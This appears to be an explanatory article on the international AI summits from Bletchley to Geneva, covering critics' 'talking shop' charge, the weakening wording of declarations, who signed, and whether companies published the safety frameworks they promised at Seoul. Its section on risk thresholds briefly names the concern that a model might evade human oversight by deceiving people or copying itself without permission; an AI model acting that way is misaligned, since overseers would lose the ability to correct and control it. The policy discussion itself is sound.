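# AI safety summits as "talking shops": criticism of their enforcement, industry influence and exclusion of civil society

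## What are the AI summits, and what do critics mean by "talking shop"?

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments discuss what to do about artificial intelligence. Technology companies, researchers and some campaigners also attend. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have hosted since then, and Switzerland will host the fifth in June 2027. The series was not founded by a treaty, and no international organisation runs it. A summit normally ends with a political declaration that does not legally bind the governments that endorse it, and companies often make their own promises there.

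A talking shop is a body that produces discussion and statements but no action. Critics have accused the summits of this since before the first one opened. A commentary in PoliticsHome asked whether the British summit was a distraction that would yield "performative and non-binding policy". After the Paris summit of 2025, an interviewee told Euronews (2025) that on fundamental rights "signatories just committed to talking more". Supporters of the idea had the same worry. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* quoted Julian David, chief executive of the trade association techUK, who praised Bletchley but warned that "a showpiece every six months" would achieve little.

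Some defenders dispute the claim that the summits led to no action, pointing to the government institutes for testing AI that came out of Bletchley. Others think the talk had value in itself. Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told reporters at Bletchley that China's presence would make the conversation about AI "truly global". David thought a discussion that included both China and the United States was better than one among only like-minded countries.

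### From Bletchley to Geneva

| Host and date | Title | Participants (approximate) | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (Bletchley Park), 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 100 invited guests | Bletchley Declaration (28 countries and the EU); British and American AI safety institutes; an international scientific report |
| South Korea with the United Kingdom (Seoul and online), 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 27 countries and the EU at ministerial level, plus companies | Seoul Declaration; Frontier AI Safety Commitments by sixteen companies; a plan to link the safety institutes |
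| France, with India as co-chair (Paris), 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit | More than 1,000 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI (61 signatories, without the United States and United Kingdom) |
| India (New Delhi), 16–21 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | 600,000, including exhibition visitors | New Delhi Declaration (88 endorsers at first, later 92); pledges by 13 AI developers |
| Switzerland (Geneva), 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva AI Summit | Still to come | Theme: "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |
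| United Arab Emirates, 2028 | Still to come | Still to come | Still to come |

The summits' titles changed as their focus did. Bletchley dealt with the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at the time. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, credited Bletchley with making safety a leading concern of AI policy. It described Seoul as a "mini summit", where leaders joined by video and only ministers attended in person. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, added "innovation" and "inclusivity" to the agenda. The Seoul organisers also dropped "safety" from the title, and France then added "action". According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, "action" essentially meant adopting AI, and the French government used the event to announce more than €109 billion of investment.

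The New Delhi summit was the first held in the Global Majority, the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East where most of the world's people live. Its organisers spoke of sharing AI's benefits more widely. But Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, saw it as continuing the Paris summit's move away from governance and safety towards innovation and the promotion of national AI companies.

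The attendance figures measure different things, so comparing them can mislead. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported that Matt Clifford, who helped plan Bletchley for the British prime minister, limited attendance because the venue was small and he wanted a focused meeting. For Seoul, Australia's Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 27 countries and the EU behind the ministers' statement, while the Philippine News Agency reported representatives of only 19 countries at the summit. The Indian government's figure of about 600,000, published by Digital India (2026), covers everyone who came in person over six days. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said at the closing press conference that the exhibition had more than 500,000 visitors, according to News On AIR's *India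 AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement* (2026). New Delhi's total therefore describes attendance at something close to a trade fair that included a summit, and comparing it with Bletchley's doesn't show how many more people had a say.

Participants at Bletchley planned a summit every six months, but only Seoul kept to that schedule. Paris came almost nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi a year after Paris. Geneva will follow sixteen months after New Delhi, based on the dates in the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, named the United Arab Emirates as the 2028 host when he announced the Geneva meeting.

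### How a summit works

Almost everything about an AI summit depends on the host government. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025), a policy memo from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative written shortly before the Paris summit, explains that governments volunteer to host and that there is no fixed procedure for choosing between them. The host decides whom to invite and what to discuss, and the main focus has largely followed its national priorities.

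Officials known as sherpas, each the personal representative of a head of state or government, do most of the negotiating before a summit begins. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, officials in Brussels circulated the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) as a text "to be adopted" there. Its opening line still had "XX" in place of the number of participating countries, which the final version on the Canadian Prime Minister's website gives as "over 100". Campaigners who travelled to Paris hoping to change the wording were probably too late.

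Early drafting does not settle everything, though. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris statement. Fortune (2026) reported that the New Delhi declaration appeared a day later than most people expected. Governments kept signing it after the summit closed, and LatestLY (2026) reported 92 signatories in early March.

The summits have come to include both restricted official meetings and side events. At Bletchley, ministers from all the invited governments met on the first day and a smaller group of leaders met on the second. Seoul used the same invitation list, with China at the ministers' meeting only. Reporters could not enter the Bletchley roundtables and relied on the chairs' accounts afterwards. *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, says that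 the second day has consistently been given to closed conversations between governments and companies, with very few campaigners present. Paris had about 100 side events over about ten days, and CSIS wrote that the people at them "seemed to be having an entirely separate, although very lively, summit".

No permanent office keeps the records or follows up on promises after each summit. The UN climate conferences have one because countries first agreed a treaty, which created a secretariat (a standing administrative office) that now organises the yearly meeting. With AI, the meetings came first. Velasco and colleagues saw advantages in this looser arrangement, because a president or prime minister who can shape an event has a reason to invest in it. Summits can also be organised quickly. Clifford's team put Bletchley together within ten weeks of the announcement. But each host can drop what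 the last one started. Seoul's organisers asked companies to bring their plans for managing risk to Paris, where the companies instead showed new products. Switzerland is preparing its own summit in the same host-led way, under a delegate its government chose, the former CERN director Fabiola Gianotti.

### Soft law, civil society and accountability

Lawyers call declarations and company promises of this sort soft law, meaning written norms that states or firms accept without a legal obligation. A company's public promise is usually called a voluntary commitment when no law requires it and no authority enforces it. Soft law can still have effects, because governments may later copy it into binding rules, or a firm may keep its word to protect its reputation. Velasco and colleagues noted that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI built on commitments from earlier summits. Critics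 who say a commitment does nothing therefore need evidence beyond the fact that it isn't binding.

Civil society means organisations outside government and business, such as trade unions, rights groups, charities and campaigns, though in practice the boundaries are unclear. The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) has a single heading for "academia and civil society". It includes the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign against biased software, but also Stanford University and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public body. A host can therefore report a large civil society presence by using a definition that few campaigners would accept.

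The most troublesome term is accountability, which here requires a duty to report on one's conduct, someone able to judge the report, and consequences if the judgement is bad. Velasco and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google DeepMind, wrote that the regular rhythm of summits "keeps stakeholders accountable". By this definition that is too generous, because a meeting every year or so gives companies an occasion to report and an audience, but nobody in the audience has the job of judging and the only penalty is embarrassment. Deshmukh and colleagues feared a worse outcome, in which voluntary schemes create an "illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before.

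### Four claims inside one complaint

People who call the summits a talking shop may mean any of four things:

1. The texts bind nobody.
2. Nobody checks whether governments and companies keep their promises.
3. The people whom AI affects cannot get in, or get in only at the margins.
4. Technology companies shape what governments discuss.

Critics often make several of these claims together. When 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, The Next Web reported critics who expected it to have no real impact and also thought big technology companies had manipulated it. Amba Kak, the executive director of the AI Now Institute and a co-author of its later paper on New Delhi, spoke at the time of "a complete industry capture of this conversation", in remarks that the institute republished. She feared that if industry set the tone for regulation, the rules would entrench the companies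 already on top. Stronger enforcement would not answer this criticism of industry influence, because rules that favour the largest firms do more harm when they are binding.

The other claims can also be true independently of each other. Ministers and chief executives could negotiate a binding treaty behind closed doors, which would address the complaint about enforcement but not the one about exclusion. An independent institute could track a voluntary promise and publish the results, even though no court could enforce it. A summit can also admit more people without giving them much influence. Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, welcomed the fact that the New Delhi summit, unlike the earlier ones, was not invitation-only, but objected that organisers had left civil society out of the main discussions on the day the big technology chiefs attended.

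Including more participants in the summits may make it harder to agree on a strict declaration. CSIS thought that the size of the Paris summit made consensus much harder to reach than at Bletchley. The New Delhi text had even more signatories, and Dawn reported complaints that it was too generic to protect the public. These two cases do not prove that wide participation weakens a text, since the hosts' priorities had also changed. But anyone who wants both a stricter declaration and wider participation has to explain how a larger group would agree to stricter terms.

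### Two groups of critics

One group of critics, mostly rights organisations and trade unions, says the summits neglect harm that AI is already doing. Shortly before Bletchley, more than 100 organisations signed an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling the summit "a missed opportunity". According to North Edinburgh News, the Trades Union Congress (Britain's union federation), Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter, and its signatories complained that organisers had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. As an example of what was at stake, Mary Towers, a policy officer at the union federation, described to Computer Weekly software that recruits, directs and assesses staff, sometimes without accounting for context, and that can push the pace of work beyond what people can sustain. Abeba Birhane, then an adviser at the Mozilla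 Foundation, called talk of human extinction a smokescreen that lets developers evade responsibility.

The other group thinks that the summits have failed to restrain the most capable systems, which it fears could cause a catastrophe or slip out of human control. Many of its members left Bletchley encouraged, but Paris dismayed them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, urged countries not to sign the Paris statement, and its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, told Euronews that the statement did not address security threats. Herbie Bradley, formerly of Britain's AI Safety Institute, read a leaked draft and found nothing concrete in it on technical research or government testing. Bradley told the news site Transformer that it was "effectively nothing except for platitudes". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity",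 the same phrase the unions had used about Bletchley.

The unions and Amodei criticised the summits for nearly opposite reasons. The unions were angry about the attention to future dangers in 2023, while Amodei's side wanted that attention and regretted its disappearance in Paris. The unions' side expected the change of theme to bring in questions about jobs, market power and who benefits from AI, but Alanoca and Okolo found those questions still at the edge of the programme in New Delhi.

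Both groups want the summits to produce more than statements, but their proposals can conflict. Velasco and colleagues, who include the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and a Future of Life Institute staff member, proposed two tracks. The core track would bring together the leading AI states to discuss advanced AI, possibly with the main companies as observers, and a broader second track would cover AI in the public interest. Alanoca and Okolo want civil society to help design the agenda, and a union federation with that aim could reasonably see the core track as another meeting that excludes it.

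## Do the summit declarations oblige anyone to do anything?

The summit declarations do not legally oblige anyone to do anything. They have no ratification procedure, no date on which duties begin and no way to settle disputes, all of which a treaty normally has. Their value therefore depends largely on what they say about who should do what and by when, and this wording has changed a good deal since 2023.

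### What the governments wrote

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the countries mostly "affirm", "welcome", "recognise" and "encourage". Their firmest verb is "resolve". They resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI. The words "as appropriate" let each government decide whether it needs to act. The countries also affirmed that frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. None of this has a deadline, and the only date in the text is 2024, when the countries looked forward to meeting again. They were much bolder about the danger itself,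 accepting that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

The Seoul summit produced two government texts. The leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed the shorter one, which the UK government published as *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). They "support" efforts to create AI safety institutes, "strive" to promote cooperation on safety research, and only "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at the same summit. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the longer *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Its strongest phrase, "we are committed", appears only in the passages on innovation and inclusion, which cover matters such as small firms' access to AI resources and better AI education. In the section on safety, the ministers "recognize",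 "encourage", "acknowledge" and "plan". They set a target date for one of their plans, hoping to have proposals on how much risk is too much ready by the Paris summit.

The Paris statement, in the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, mostly lists six priorities and describes projects that participants had already launched. The signatories "recognize the need" to know more about AI's effect on jobs, and say they "will keep addressing" the risks to reliable information. In their most definite undertaking, they reaffirm a commitment to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, both of which the UN General Assembly had included in its 2024 agreement on digital policy, the Global Digital Compact.

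The usual verb in the New Delhi declaration is "take note". In the version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), participants take note of seven schemes and documents, including a charter on access to AI, a network of scientific institutions and a handbook on training workers. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times and "non-binding" three times. The last sentence comes closest to a promise, with participants saying they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations". The words "safety", "risk", "governance" and "human rights" do not occur.

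The declarations' wording about understanding AI's risks has changed since Bletchley. In 2023 the countries declared that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks", and of ways to address them, was "especially urgent". In 2026 they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

The discussions in New Delhi did not change this wording. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft that officials in Brussels circulated on 10 February, six days before the summit opened. It lacks the list of countries but otherwise differs from the final text only in spelling and grammar.

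### Obligation, precision and delegation

Scholars of international relations have a more exact way of comparing such texts. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, treated legal force as a matter of degree and measured it on three scales:

- **Obligation** is the extent to which a rule legally binds the states that accept it. At the bottom of the scale, states expressly deny any legal intent.
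- **Precision** is how clearly a rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. At the bottom, nobody could tell whether a state had complied.
- **Delegation** is how much authority states give a third party, such as a court or an international organisation, to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes. At the bottom, states just bargain among themselves.

European Union law scores high on obligation, precision and delegation, because it binds the member states, sets out many duties in detail and gives a court the last word. The Seoul ministers' clause on risk thresholds scores low on obligation, because the ministers "plan to collaborate" on identifying thresholds, with the "ambition" of developing proposals. The clause is fairly precise by the standards of these summits, since it has a subject, an intended product and a date. It scores nothing for delegation, because the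 ministers named companies, civil society and academics as partners but gave nobody the job of producing the proposals or judging their quality.

| Clause | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley: countries "encourage all relevant actors" to be open about managing dangerous capabilities | Very low: encouragement, mostly aimed at others | Low: openness need only be "context-appropriate" | None |
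| Seoul: ministers "plan to collaborate" on identifying risk thresholds | Low: a plan and an "ambition" | Moderate: subject, product and target date | None |
| Paris: participants "reaffirmed their commitment to initiate" two UN bodies on AI | Low: a political commitment | Moderate: two named bodies, but no date | Slight: the bodies can discuss and advise, not judge |
| New Delhi: participants "take note" of a charter on access to AI | None: the charter is "voluntary and non-binding" | Very low: no conduct required | None |

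The summit declarations imposed little obligation from the start, and the larger decline, between Seoul and New Delhi, was in their precision. The Paris clause is a partial exception, and both UN bodies did go ahead. But governments had already made that promise at the UN, so the summit deserves little credit.

### What happened to the risk thresholds?

A risk threshold here is the point at which a model would pose a severe danger unless its developer added safeguards. The Seoul ministers worried that a model might give meaningful help to a group trying to make chemical or biological weapons, or that it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Without a shared threshold, each company decides for itself when its product has become too dangerous.

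Public accounts described the plan to prepare proposals in increasingly strong terms. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". In it, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". Computer Weekly's headline, *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*, presented the plan as a decision to draw limits.

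The Paris statement contains no thresholds, no proposals for any and no new date for them. Its signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". If officials prepared proposals in the nine months after Seoul, their governments did not adopt them in the Paris text. The New Delhi Declaration does not mention thresholds either.

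Scientists have kept working on thresholds for dangerous capabilities. According to *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, Yoshua Bengio presented the latest International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, and that report discusses them. But the report is an expert review of research and commits no government to a limit. Sixteen companies had promised at Seoul to set thresholds for their own models, so when governments stopped doing their part of the work, the developers were left to decide where the limits should be.

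The ministers did not strictly break a promise, because they had announced only a plan and an ambition. The lapse is harder to excuse politically. This was one of the few clauses in any summit text that an outsider could check against a date, and two summits later, nothing in the declarations shows that governments finished the work.

### Who signed, and who refused

China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) described as the first major international declaration on AI safety signed by both China and the United States. Chinese officials attended the ministers' meeting at Seoul, but China did not sign, and the regulatory news service MLex (2024) reported that it was not part of the agreements. The UK government emphasised that China had taken part in person and gave no reason for China's absence from the ministers' list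 of signatories. Brazil and Ireland, which had also endorsed Bletchley, are missing from that list too, so a missing name is not necessarily a protest.

China signed the Paris declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a British government spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and not enough on the "harder questions around national security". Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated this explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords five months later, adding that Britain had signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, told the BBC it was "difficult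 to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied that it was following the United States.

The American reasons are less certain because the United States declined to give them, the Law Gazette reported. CSIS relayed reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit fits that account. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," Vance told delegates, as quoted by Nover (2025) in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, adding that his subject was AI opportunity. Apparently, then, the United States wanted less governance in the statement, while Britain wanted more.

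A year later both countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, along with China. News reports give different totals for that text, mainly because governments kept joining and because some reporters counted only countries:

- **21 February 2026:** 88 endorsers. Deccan Chronicle's *88 Countries Endorse New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) explains that these were 86 countries and two international organisations, which is why some reports give 86.
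- **24 February:** 91, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).
- **By early March:** 92. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs has 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Colombia appears to have been the last to join.

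Russia and Ukraine are on the list, as are Iran and Israel. Seven states that had signed in Paris are missing, including Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand.

### Was wider agreement bought with weaker content?

Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) quotes Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". She argued that American support for it, after the United States had refused to sign the declaration in Paris, showed "what kind of agenda it is", namely one that the AI industry had approved.

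The wording gives this argument considerable support. The Paris statement refers to human rights, gender equality, inclusive dialogue and the UN's work on AI governance. The New Delhi text omits all of these and adds two promises to respect national sovereignty or national laws. The day before its release, the head of the American delegation told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In that speech, published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he also warned against "purely symbolic" international efforts. The United States then endorsed the declaration, which places almost no demands on anyone. Brookings read the endorsement more hopefully, as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while rejecting binding rules and new international bodies.

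Britain's decision to sign the New Delhi Declaration is harder to explain. It рefused to sign in Paris in 2025, complaining that the text lacked clarity on global governance and avoided hard questions of national security. The New Delhi Declaration has a paragraph on secure AI systems, but it does not mention national security or address global governance. By the same standards, Britain should have refused again. Perhaps those objections were never the real reason for its refusal, or perhaps ministers had lowered their expectations of what a summit could agree.

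Still, a large or divided group does not always produce a bland text. The United States and China both accepted Bletchley's language on catastrophic harm. The Seoul ministers' statement had one fewer country and a more precise clause on thresholds. Paris lost two major signatories without becoming more precise. The change of government in Washington in January 2025 probably mattered more than the number of countries. India also wanted a summit about access and development, and many governments that joined in 2026 had good reason to care about that. To get more signatories, they gave up content on safety, rights and governance, but no legal force, because the earlier texts had none.

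### The critics, and the case for soft law

Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026) is among the harshest criticisms of the summits. Erika Guevara Rosas, a senior director at the organisation, called them "largely irrelevant and ineffective at advancing binding rights protections". Amnesty wanted states to prohibit technologies that are incompatible with human rights and to give the public a real say. It was concerned about harms like one it documented in 2024 in the Indian state of Telangana, where an automated system excluded thousands of people from welfare, including help with food and housing. A declaration that takes note of a playbook does not help people who lose food support because of such a system.

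Amnesty issued its statement on 20 February (Amnesty International USA, *India's AI Impact Summit Fails to Rein in Destructive Practices*, 2026), a day before the Indian government released the declaration. The final text gave Amnesty no reason to change its view. The following month, Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American digital rights group, similarly complained that the summit had promoted rapid deployment of AI while avoiding limits, responsibilities and remedies.

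People who worry about extreme risks had also been unhappy since the Paris summit. Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, argued in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* that like-minded countries would have to find other forums to continue the work on safety. After the New Delhi summit, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome included none of it.

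Defenders of soft law can reply that binding rules were never an option at these meetings, and that a weak text may be better than waiting years for a strong one. A Carnegie Endowment study (2000) found that governments preferred non-binding agreements to the long process of drafting and implementing a treaty. Such agreements are also easy to join. New Zealand added its name to the Bletchley Declaration almost a year late, and Bangladesh joined the New Delhi text within three days of its release.

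Soft law can also bring in rivals who would never accept a common court or inspector, as it did at Bletchley and New Delhi. But China did not sign at Seoul and the United States did not sign in Paris, although signing would have imposed no legal duty on either. Their refusals make it harder to dismiss the declarations as empty, because governments that thought the words had no consequences would have had little reason to risk bad publicity by rejecting them.

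A voluntary declaration suits cooperation between testing institutes much better than it suits risk thresholds for dangerous models. When every country gains from doing the same thing, such as using compatible methods to test models, writing the method down may be enough, because nobody benefits from departing from it. But a country that limits its companies' dangerous models may lose ground to one that doesn't, so each has a motive to ignore the declaration and hope that others obey it.

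The most ambitious claim for soft law is that it prepares the way for binding rules. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long campaigned for stricter control of AI, told Dawn that the commitments made in New Delhi were "not completely inconsequential". He told Nolan he hoped they would begin a process leading to binding international agreements. That can happen, but the Carnegie Endowment's case studies give this hope only limited support, because in them soft law supplemented binding law and rarely stood alone. *Hard vs. Soft Law*, by Shaffer and Pollack, argues that the two can conflict as well as complement each other, since a state that dislikes a binding rule can promote a softer one against it. A government that opposes regulation could use the New Delhi text this way by citing its endorsement of "industry-led voluntary measures".

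The Seoul ministers' statement would be more useful than the New Delhi Declaration to someone drafting a law. The ministers linked their concern about weapons to existing international law, including the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention, and described capabilities that a regulator could try to define and test. The New Delhi Declaration gives a legislator far less to work from, because most of its clauses only acknowledge that some voluntary scheme exists.

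## Have AI companies kept the safety promises they made at the summits?

AI companies have only partly kept their main summit promise. Most of those that agreed at Seoul to publish a safety framework did so. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it does if it finds them. But many of these documents are vague, and by mid-2026 four leading developers had loosened their pledges to stop work on a model that became too dangerous.

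### What the companies promised

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made in May 2024, are the most specific company promises to come out of a summit. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI also joined just before the Paris summit.

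The full text, as copied in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has three outcomes:

1. Companies "effectively identify, assess and manage risks". Each one sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, monitors how close its models are to them, and explains how it will keep the risk below them.
2. Companies are "accountable" for developing and deploying their models safely. They assign staff and resources to the job and keep reviewing their internal rules.
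3. Companies are "appropriately transparent" to outsiders, including governments, unless publication would increase the danger or give away too much sensitive commercial information.

The toughest promise is in the part on managing risk, where companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below their thresholds. The UK government featured this promise prominently in its announcement. The companies also agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

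Each company sets its own risk thresholds, with advice from its home government only "as appropriate", and judges whether its safeguards have brought a risk below them. In practice it also decides whether its models count as frontier AI, which the text defines as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Companies are supposed to explain how they chose their thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations, and a closing note adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". But the text doesn't make anyone outside the company responsible for assessing this.

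Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, as long as they publish their reasons. OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, Anna Makanju, said she was "particularly glad" that the commitments emphasised refining approaches alongside the science, according to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). Days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that it had disbanded a team working on the long-term dangers of advanced AI.

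Later company pledges did not build on these. The pledges developers made in New Delhi in 2026 were to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. Both are useful, but they have little to do with severe risks.

### Who published a safety framework?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list of published frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, the list included twelve companies, and xAI's entry was still a draft. In December 2025 it included the same twelve. xAI had finished its framework by then, but none of the companies that had missed the deadline had published one.

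| Signatories | Safety framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Published |
| Magic, Nvidia (both joined in February 2025) | Published |
| IBM | Only a summary of its existing AI governance practices |
| Samsung | Only a framework for AI that runs on devices |
| Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | None |
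| 01.AI, MiniMax (both joined in February 2025) | None |

The number of companies with frameworks was still twelve in March 2026, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine leading developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven of them had signed the Seoul commitments, and two of those seven, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no framework almost sixteen months after the deadline. Z.ai's chief executive had meanwhile signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

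Mistral received the lowest overall score of the nine companies. It replied, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt. It also argued that its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that a few companies "deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" is itself a risk. This is a serious argument about how to make AI safe, but it doesn't explain why the framework Mistral promised to publish is missing, since the company was already releasing downloadable models when it made that promise.

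METR's list records which documents exist but does not grade them. The Midas Project, a technology watchdog group, assessed whether each company had done everything it promised. In a press release nine days after the deadline, it announced that ten of the original sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment (The Midas Project, 2025). Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Meta was among the ten, although METR counts its framework as published. The grades are one campaigning group's opinion of how good the policies are, so a difference between a C and a D means little, but the absence of a document is much less open to dispute.

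Compliance also looks like weaker evidence of what the Seoul summit achieved, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have the best-known frameworks, already had them before it opened. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, eight months earlier. The summit probably deserves more credit for bringing in companies such as Naver, G42 and Amazon.

### What do the frameworks contain?

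A company could be included in METR's count by publishing a document that promises very little. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve texts, which allows a rough check against the central Seoul promise "not to develop or deploy". Nine set out conditions for halting the deployment of a model, and eight for halting its development. Only six do both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. So at the end of 2025, fewer than a third of the twenty signatories had a published policy covering both halves of the promise.

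Three frameworks, from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, have no capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before it needed stronger safeguards. This is not necessarily a breach, because the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimating risk. Cohere's framework has no conditions for halting development or deployment, but it covers illegal discrimination and child sexual exploitation, which many of the others leave out, so rights organisations might prefer it. Most of the frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, because the companies had promised a document about "severe risks". Full compliance with Seoul would therefore not address the workplace software that trade unions complained of before Bletchley.

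*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison. Researchers from the risk management organisation SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company could score 54% by copying the best existing practice on every criterion, so the low scores do not simply reflect an impossible standard.

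The researchers found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major decisions, including whether to pause development. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. An outsider could not use such a document to predict what the company would do in a crisis, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its promises.

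Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present in the text, and they warn that documents may not reflect practice. Companies may be more or less careful than their frameworks suggest. The Future of Life Institute sought evidence of practice by surveying companies. Its index describes the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. Anthropic's entry rests on the company's own answer, and the institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' answers. Its reviewers were especially sceptical of xAI, finding no procedure that linked a breached threshold to a decision about releasing the model, which would make the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

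### The promises to the White House

The best measurement of whether AI companies keep voluntary promises covers their commitments to the White House rather than their summit promises. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from fifteen companies, and Apple agreed to them the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking their wording from the commitments. One indicator is whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. The paper gave a company a point only if material the company had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. It did not use leaks or news reports.

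The sixteen companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI did best with 83.3% and Apple worst with 13%. The weakest category was the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

These scores measure public disclosure, so they don't show that companies broke about half their promises. A company may guard its model weights well and have good reasons not to describe how. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues also point out that some of the companies hardly develop models, so a promise to protect weights is a poor fit for them. The 17% score probably understates the companies' security, but nobody outside them can tell by how much.

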